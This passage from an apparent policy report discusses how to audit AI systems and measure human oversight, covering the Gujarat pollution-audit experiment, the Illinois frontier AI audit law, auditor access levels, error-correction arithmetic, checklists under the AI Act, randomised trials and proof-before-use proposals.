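Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water and at the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings account for part of this drop, and capping the top 1 percent reduces the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The regulator's penalties probably explain why, since even with honest reports they gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

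The experiment can't show which reform mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still make up the numbers, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but no comparison group had the other reforms without the bonuses.

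### From factories to AI

Hiring audits resemble the Gujarat audits in that many employers need one, the calculation is standard, and a second auditor can repeat it. A city could charge employers a fee, assign auditors at random and have another firm redo a fifth of the audits. The second firm would need to draw its own sample from the employer's records, because repeating the calculation on hand-picked data would only check the arithmetic.

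The comparison is weaker for *frontier* developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Honest auditors who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but they may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because that question is hard. A bonus for matching the second opinion could then reward auditors for conventional judgements instead of accurate ones.

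Random rechecks also deter less when there are few audits. If each report has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked. An auditor who has one client and files one false report a year has only a 20 percent chance each year. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a regulator would do better to recheck part of every audit.

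Random assignment also has a drawback, because an auditor may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. They add that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but they doubt this is enough without oversight.

### What the auditor may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's internal workings, including its *weights*, the numbers set during training. *Outside-the-box* access covers documents, code, training data, internal test results and details of how the developer or deployer uses the system. Interviews with staff can help an auditor interpret this material.

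Each kind could reveal something about the warehouse employer's software, and an auditor who had only that kind would miss something.

| Access | What the auditor could learn | A failure she would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How the software scores the CVs she submits | It misreads foreign job titles, and all her test CVs are local |
| Internals | Which job titles the software can't recognise | The recruiter's overrides never reach the email system |
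| Documents and staff | What the provider tested and what recruiters complain about | The manual describes a repair that nobody installed |

Rare failures are especially hard to find from outputs alone. If one input in 10,000 triggers a fault, an auditor who tries 1,000 random inputs has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. She would need about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. With access to the model's internals, she can use its calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. She can also retrain a copy slightly to test whether a model that refuses dangerous requests could answer them if someone removed the refusals.

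Audits still need output tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which output tests rely on, is the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system and works however the system is built. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the version the public uses, with the same settings and surrounding software.

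Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and every auditor with a copy is another target for thieves. Training methods are also valuable to competitors. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal protections. A developer can let auditors run analyses remotely without downloading the weights, have them work in a secure room on its premises, and bind them to confidentiality.

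These protections address most of the security objection, but they can weaken the audit. An auditor who isn't allowed to copy anything or take notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding six months later. The developer could instead keep the auditor's working papers sealed on its own site, where a second auditor or a court could inspect them. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, so that nobody mistakes a week of output tests for a full examination.

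### Who reads the report and who must act

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make the makers and users of algorithms accountable, and that much depends on the institutions around the audit. It considers third parties especially important. The Cornell students who searched employers' websites were third-party auditors with no contract to lose. Such outsiders can choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they often see only what is public, and the organisation they audit can ignore them.

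Scholars of accountability use the word *forum* for a body that can demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences. A regulator, a court or a board of directors can be one. If the warehouse auditor reports only to the manager who bought the software, her findings don't reach a forum. Publishing them may put pressure on the company, but mainly if it has a reputation to protect.

Before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator reviewed most audits only as a formality because it considered them too inaccurate to use. Plants went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator never followed them up. Because the regulator did nothing with the results, auditors had little reason to measure carefully, which in turn left the regulator with figures it didn't trust and had little reason to act on.

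### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law, formerly bill SB 315, defines large frontier developers as those with revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of them to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The audit therefore does not cover errors such as a misread job title, even if the hiring software runs on one of these models.

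The final text from the Illinois General Assembly settles the five choices as follows:

| Choice | What the law provides | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and pay | The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the result | The developer can hire someone else next year |
| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with the section on frameworks and reporting? | The developer writes the framework |
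| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, though the developer may forbid copying and restrict notes | Findings may be hard to defend later |
| Readers | The public and two state bodies receive a redacted report within 30 days | The developer makes the redactions |
| Action | The auditor recommends improvements | The audit clause doesn't require the developer to carry them out |

What the auditor is asked to check matters most here. A developer can pass by keeping modest promises, and it may rewrite a promise it finds difficult if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. But the framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model is too dangerous to deploy and how it manages risks from its own internal use of models. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have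 real power, which a good auditor could examine by asking who last stopped a release.

The law permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A description of an unrepaired security hole could be redacted, although it may be the finding the state most needs. DLA Piper notes that no provision gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. Such a right need not make secrets public, because the law already exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests.

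The findings can still have consequences, because violating the framework is against the law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the largest first penalty would be 0.2 percent of that. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens can't sue under it, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

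OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's AI accountability bill, but TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, also quotes the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, who replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. TechNet's objection has some force because two auditors could easily disagree about what counts as substantial compliance, even if, as Didech says, firms are available to do the audits.

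### Voluntary audits and pledges

California has focused on the auditors. Its governor has signed SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. The California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These laws may make it harder for an unqualified firm to sell clean reports, but a developer can still decline an audit unless another law requires one.

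According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write standards for auditors, with a basic level for legal compliance and an advanced one for safety. Shared standards would answer part of TechNet's objection. A draft federal bill that DLA Piper describes would have the government license and oversee the organisations that developers hire.

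On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary. A board committee can hold the company to account if it has the power to delay a release and its members don't depend on the chief executive. Otherwise the audited company is the only body that can act on the audit.

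In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside an AI developer. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could talk to staff and see test results before a release, whereas a yearly auditor may arrive months after it.

Evaluators could also grow too close to the developer that hosts them. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms reported more honestly under different incentives. A developer could apply that lesson by letting an outside body choose, pay and rotate the evaluators. The developer would also have to decide whom the evaluators can tell if they think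 a release is unsafe and the company disagrees.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes *AI Assurance Levels*, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. They range from a time-limited examination of particular systems to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. The paper also calls for deep and secure access for auditors and considers alternatives to having the developer pay for the audit. A published level would let a customer or insurer tell a brief test from a thorough investigation, but it would not oblige anyone to act on the findings.

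### Measuring what an audit changes

The number of findings per audit is hard to interpret, because a report with no findings could mean that the system is sound or that the auditor was careless. A regulator can learn more by planting known faults in a test copy of the system and its records, as an employer does with seeded errors, and counting how many the auditor reports.

**Disagreement on re-audit** gives an idea of what both auditors missed. Suppose one finds *n*₁ faults and another, working independently, finds *n*₂, with *m* faults in both reports. If all faults are equally easy to find,

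estimated number of faults = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one auditor reports 12 faults, another reports 10, and 6 appear in both reports, the estimated total is 20. Together the auditors found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are harder to find than others and two auditors with the same restricted access will tend to miss the same ones. A second review can still find many faults that the first missed, as it did when New York's comptroller rechecked the city's work on hiring audits.

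The **share of findings fixed and verified** should count only fixes confirmed by a retest. If an audit produces 40 findings, the developer marks 32 as fixed, and a retest confirms 24, the share is 60 percent, not 80. The auditor should report serious findings separately, because a developer could fix 24 typing errors in its documents and leave a dangerous fault unfixed.

To count **deployments changed or stopped**, the auditor needs a record of what the developer planned before the audit began. Without one, the developer can claim that the findings prompted a delay it had already scheduled. A high count isn't always good, since delaying a safe and useful system keeps people from benefiting from it, so someone should later check whether the reasons for each delay proved correct. The record should also include the dates of the audit and the release, because an audit that finishes after the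 release can't stop it.

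## Measuring the whole arrangement

An agency can run reviews, appeals, records and audits that each work fairly well and still leave most of its wrong decisions in place. Suppose its software makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 500 of them wrong. Staff sign off every case but have time to review only 20 percent carefully, including about 100 of the wrong decisions. They catch 60 of those. A fifth of these overrides never take effect, perhaps because the letter has already gone out, so only 48 of the 500 wrong decisions get corrected.

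The other 452 have to appeal. If 10 percent of them do, 80 percent of those appeals succeed and 90 percent of the winners receive a remedy, about 33 more people get one. Together, review and appeals correct about 81 of the 500 errors, or 16 percent. The agency can truthfully report that a human signed off on every case. If nobody with a correct decision appealed, it can also report that it reversed 80 percent of the decisions people challenged.

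The calculation fits in one formula:

share of errors corrected = R + (1 − R)A

R, the share of errors that review corrects, equals the share of cases reviewed × the hit rate × the share of overrides that take effect. A, the share of the remaining errors that appeals correct, equals the appeal rate × the success rate × the share of winners who receive redress. In the example, R is 0.096 and A is 0.072. The table shows what happens when the agency changes one rate and leaves the rest unchanged.

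| Change | Errors corrected | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 16% |
| Every winner receives redress | 84 | 17% |
| Every appeal against a wrong decision succeeds | 89 | 18% |
| Every override takes effect | 92 | 18% |
| Hit rate rises from 60 to 90 percent | 103 | 21% |
| Careful review of 40 percent of cases | 125 | 25% |
| Appeal rate rises from 10 to 50 percent | 211 | 42% |
| Careful review of every case | 259 | 52% |

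Even excellent training for reviewers would correct only 22 more errors here, because reviewers never properly look at four-fifths of the cases. Increasing the number of appeals would help far more. The agency can't order people to appeal, but it can write clearer letters or refer cases automatically. Carefully reviewing every case would help most, but it would take five times as many reviewers.

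Records and audits can reduce the number of errors below 500. Suppose 150 of the errors come from one fault, which someone finds in the log and repairs. The repair prevents more errors than review and appeals together correct. If review and appeals still correct the same share of the remaining 350 errors, they correct about 56, and 294 people are left with a wrong decision instead of 419.

### What the calculation leaves out

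Reviewers also turn some correct decisions into wrong ones. In the example, they carefully review 1,900 correct decisions. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, they override 38 of them, and about 30 of those overrides take effect, so the number of wrong decisions falls by about 50 rather than 81. At a rate of 5 percent, they would make 76 correct decisions wrong while correcting 48 wrong ones.

The formula counts all errors equally. Suppose 50 of the 500 errors each do ten times as much harm as any of the others. If the 81 corrected errors are all minor ones, the agency has dealt with about 9 percent of the harm. If they include all 50 serious ones, it has dealt with about 56 percent.

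One cause can also weaken every safeguard at once. If a budget cut lowers each of the six rates by a quarter, the agency corrects about 35 errors instead of 81. If instead the agency has two offices of equal size, and all the careful reviews and appeals happen at one of them, it still corrects about 77 errors, but nobody at the other office gets a remedy.

Most organisations would have to collect new data before they could fill in the formula. Seeded errors measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, and tracing tests show whether overrides and redress reached the people affected. Stop drills and retests of audit findings show how fast the agency can stop a fault at its source. To estimate the number of wrong decisions and the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, someone independent has to re-examine a random sample of decisions.

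### Checklists and the AI Act

A checklist is the easiest way to evaluate oversight. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turn the AI Act's main technical requirements into 94 checklist items with 488 questions. They developed the checklist with a bank's software and compliance teams, for providers that build recruitment software on another company's AI model. The table pairs some of their questions about Article 14 with tests that could answer them more convincingly.

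| What the overseer must be able to do | Question in the checklist | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Has she received documentation or training? | Give her cases outside those limits and count how many she flags |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Does she know the risks it poses to the people affected? | Measure her hit rate on seeded errors |
| Interpret the output | Which interpretability tools does she have? | Compare her decisions with and without the tools |
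| Override the output | How does the organisation log overrides? | Check what people received after the last 20 |
| Stop the system | How does the stop procedure work? | Time a drill |

The checklist has 40 questions on Article 14, but none is about the share of wrong outputs the overseer catches. A provider could answer all 40 truthfully without having tested any overseers. A careful provider might still include test results, since Punzi and colleagues want the questions to prompt reflection and help developers gather evidence.

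Buscemi and colleagues sort their checks under the AI Act into controls, such as documents and procedures, and tests of how something performs. All seven checks on human oversight are controls, while five of the seven on technical robustness are tests. An assessor following this scheme would stress-test the software and confirm that a person can take over, but would not find out whether that person notices when they need to.

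Langer and colleagues argue that both checklists and tests are hard to fit into a legal duty. A checklist has no obvious limit, since it might cover the overseer's skills, training and shift length, and it is unclear how often it should be repeated. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

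Test results can go out of date when the software or staff change, and it may take several studies to settle even one question, such as which kind of explanation helps overseers most. Small companies may be unable to afford that much testing. Both methods are also hard to apply to requirements that lack an agreed measure, such as the expectation in Article 14 that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias.

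These difficulties are a stronger argument against setting a single pass mark for every system than against testing itself. A regulator could require employers to measure hit and false-alarm rates on plain factual errors and show how they did it. But New York's hiring audits show the risk of letting the organisation choose the data and requiring nobody to act on the result.

### Process measures and simulations

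Process measures come from the organisation's ordinary records. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often and why reviewers reject or correct outputs, and how long they take. A high correction rate can mislead, so it also recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures. For appeals, it recommends checking how accessible the procedure is and how often the same problem recurs, because people may not appeal if they don't know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them.

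Recurrence of the same error is an especially useful measure. If an agency reverses 40 refusals because of outdated loan records one year and 45 the next, its appeals are correcting individual files, but nobody has fixed the database. Most other process measures are better for finding problems than for ruling them out.

In a simulation, people handle test cases with known answers. Seeded errors simulate the reviewer's part, but an agency can also follow an invented applicant through the whole procedure. The software wrongly refuses her application. If the reviewer misses the error, a tester appeals on her behalf and records whether a correct decision and a payment notice arrive. This can expose a broken connection between two departments that each pass their own checks. It can't show how often real applicants appeal, because the tester appeals on instruction.

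### Trials

The agency can measure how review affects plain errors by having experts re-examine the cases that reviewers changed, because the software's output already shows what would have happened without review. A trial that randomly assigned some cases to review and others to none would be a clumsier way to do this. In the worked example, with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, careful review lowers the share of wrong decisions from 5 to about 4.1 percent. A trial would need about 8,800 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

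Trials are more useful when nobody can say at the time which decision is right. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a trial in child protection in an American county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen part of a sample of 4,681, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They didn't have to look at it or follow it.

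Children in the group with the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the family's history summed up in a number left them more time to discuss what had changed in the family. The gains came mostly in the more complex cases.

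This is some of the best evidence that people and software can do well together, but the trial added software to human decisions rather than adding human review to automated ones. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the score decided alone. They estimate, based on modelling, that the teams with the score would have done better than the score alone. The study also belongs to a research programme led in part by the tool's main developer, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

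Ethics also limits trials. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, explains that the most direct way to test the influence of scores would be to show admissions staff a deliberately less favourable score for some applicants, but rules this out because it would knowingly disadvantage them. Withholding review from people who would otherwise get it raises a similar objection. An agency that can carefully review only 20 percent of its cases is in an easier position, because it can choose those cases at random and compare them with the rest. During the trial, however, it can't send the riskiest cases to its reviewers first.

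People also change as they get used to software. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this. They distinguish the effect of receiving advice for the first time from the *habituation effect*, the further change that comes with repeated use. If advice raises accuracy by six percentage points at first, but people then lose four because they stop checking it, the lasting gain is two points, which a short trial would overstate.

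Many trials give the same person advice on some cases and not on others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the result, because habits from the advised cases carry over to the unadvised ones. They propose giving some people advice throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at staggered times. This design also measures the *skilling effect*, the difference between people who have lost the advice and people who never had it. An agency needs to know this effect if it expects reviewers to take over when its software fails.

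Even a good trial may not predict what happens later. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, notes that advisers might rely on a tool differently if its false alarms increased after the experiment. It suggests randomly assigning advisers to students to separate the effect of the adviser's judgement from that of the tool. An agency could also randomly assign cases to its reviewers. Every case would still be reviewed, and large differences between reviewers would show where to look for the cause.

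### When indicators become targets

Once an indicator affects someone's pay or reputation, people have a reason to improve the number rather than the work. This tendency is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Targets meant to prevent quick acceptance can also do harm.

Suppose a manager worries that a low override rate is a sign of rubber-stamping and orders reviewers to override 10 percent of outputs. Reviewer A, whose 49 overrides in 1,000 cases cut the errors from 50 to 39, must now override 51 more. This raises the errors to about 72 if she picks the most suspicious of the remaining files, or about 88 if she picks at random to save time. Both totals are higher than the 50 errors the agency would have without her review.

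A minimum review time is just as easy to meet, because a reviewer can answer an email while the file is open. The manager then no longer sees the two-second approvals that used to reveal cursory reviews.

Organisations can also game their own results. The agency in the worked example could reduce appeals by hiding the form. It could also be lax about counting errors. If its own staff re-examine the sample and recognise only 200 of the 500 wrong decisions, 81 corrections will look like a success rate of 40 percent.

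Several precautions make these measures harder to manipulate. The organisation can use review times to decide where to investigate but keep them out of bonuses and appraisals. It can report hit rates only alongside false-alarm rates. Someone outside the department should choose the seeded errors and re-examine the sample, since a manager whose results are at stake might choose easy cases. Reading a few dozen complete files each month also helps, because a reviewer can fake a review time more easily than a sensible reason for a decision.

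### Proof before use

Green argues that a public agency should have to show that the arrangement works before it starts using an algorithm. He proposes *institutional oversight* as an alternative to rules that merely require a human overseer. The agency's leaders would have to justify the system before anyone relies on a reviewer to catch its mistakes.

The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm should have any role. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the system is, and Green gives police facial recognition as an example. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous, transparent evaluation shows the algorithm can be trusted. A trustworthy algorithm can do most of the deciding if the decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed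 cases, people should decide by default, with the algorithm helping only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

An agency that wants to combine people and software must then test them together. Green suggests testing members of the public in a laboratory first, then the professionals who would do the job. The laboratory studies are quick and reveal basic problems. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the system, including whether their overrides differ by race. Green puts the burden of proof on the agency and assumes that human oversight is ineffective until evidence shows otherwise.

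The public or an elected body then has to approve the report. Green models this step on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which since 2018 has required city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Public approval would also make it harder to blame a caseworker later, because the people who chose the system would have signed the justification for using it.

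All this costs money and would be hardest for small agencies. A town that decides 300 housing applications a year, 5 percent of them wrongly, has only 15 errors a year to learn from. Several towns could share a study, or the provider could pay for one. Each town would at least have to check that its own conditions resemble those in the study, because a reviewer with half an hour per file may perform very differently from one with two minutes.

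Delay can also harm people. Suppose staff working alone get 8 percent of 10,000 decisions a year wrong, and a new system with its safeguards would get 5 percent wrong. A year of testing and hearings then means 300 more wrong decisions. If the system is worse than the staff, the delay protects people from it, but nobody knows which is better until someone has done the tests. Some evidence, such as the hospital admissions in Grimon and Mills's trial, comes only from real use. A small randomised rollout after the laboratory tests would be a reasonable compromise.

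Another objection is that nobody demands similar proof from unaided staff. In the child-protection trial, teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers allowed for differences in risk. Green's standard partly meets this objection, because an agency can't show that an algorithm improves human decisions without measuring those decisions first. But it requires no measurement from agencies that don't propose an algorithm. The difference is partly justified, because faulty software repeats its mistake in every similar case, while a poor caseworker affects only her own cases. It would still be fairer for agencies to re-examine a random sample of all their decisions, whether people or software made them.

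### Repair, automate openly or do not deploy

When tests show that human review doesn't work, an organisation can fix it, replace it with stronger appeals, or stop using the software. The right choice depends on why review fails. Gaube and colleagues leave open what to do when meaningful oversight isn't achievable.

Repairing human review makes sense if reviewers have, or could have, knowledge that the software lacks. Gaube and colleagues list conditions that help locate the fault: whether overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, are able to act and have a workable way to do so. If a recruiter misses foreign job titles because his screen doesn't show the CV, adding it is a simple fix. If he sees the CV but has no time to read it, better training won't help.

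Green doubts that human oversight can be fully repaired. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and agencies often want both the consistency of software and the flexibility of human judgment without deciding which should take priority when they conflict. He also warns that better review can make an unjust system harder to challenge. An organisation that chooses to repair its oversight should therefore set a date for the next test and limit the software's use until then.

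Openly automating the decision makes more sense when reviewers add little and a late correction still helps. In the worked example, the agency could abolish review and still correct as many errors if 22 percent of the wrongly treated people appealed instead of 10 percent. If we also count the 30 or so correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones, 14 percent would be enough. At six minutes each, the 2,000 careful reviews took 200 hours, which staff could spend on appeals.

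But the people affected would then have to do more to get errors corrected, and every correction would come after the wrong decision had taken effect. Only 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials led to an appeal in 2024, so an agency shouldn't assume that better letters alone will get 22 percent of people to appeal. It would need to refer at least some cases automatically, and in the EU it would have to meet the conditions of Article 22.

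An agency that abolishes human review might lose good reviewers along with poor ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. Before abolishing review, the agency should check whether a few of its reviewers reliably improve decisions and could handle the difficult cases.

An agency should not deploy the software if a wrong decision does serious harm that an appeal can't undo, and tests haven't shown that reviewers catch such errors in time. It also should not deploy it if the old procedure leads to fewer mistakes. In the worked example, about 450 decisions are still wrong after review and appeals, including those the software got right and reviewers made wrong. If staff working without the software would leave only 300 wrong after appeals, the agency should let them decide. If they would leave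 800, stopping the software would do more harm than good, unless its errors are much more serious than theirs. An agency that doesn't know its staff's error rate can have them decide a few hundred past cases without seeing the software's output, and ask independent experts to check the results.
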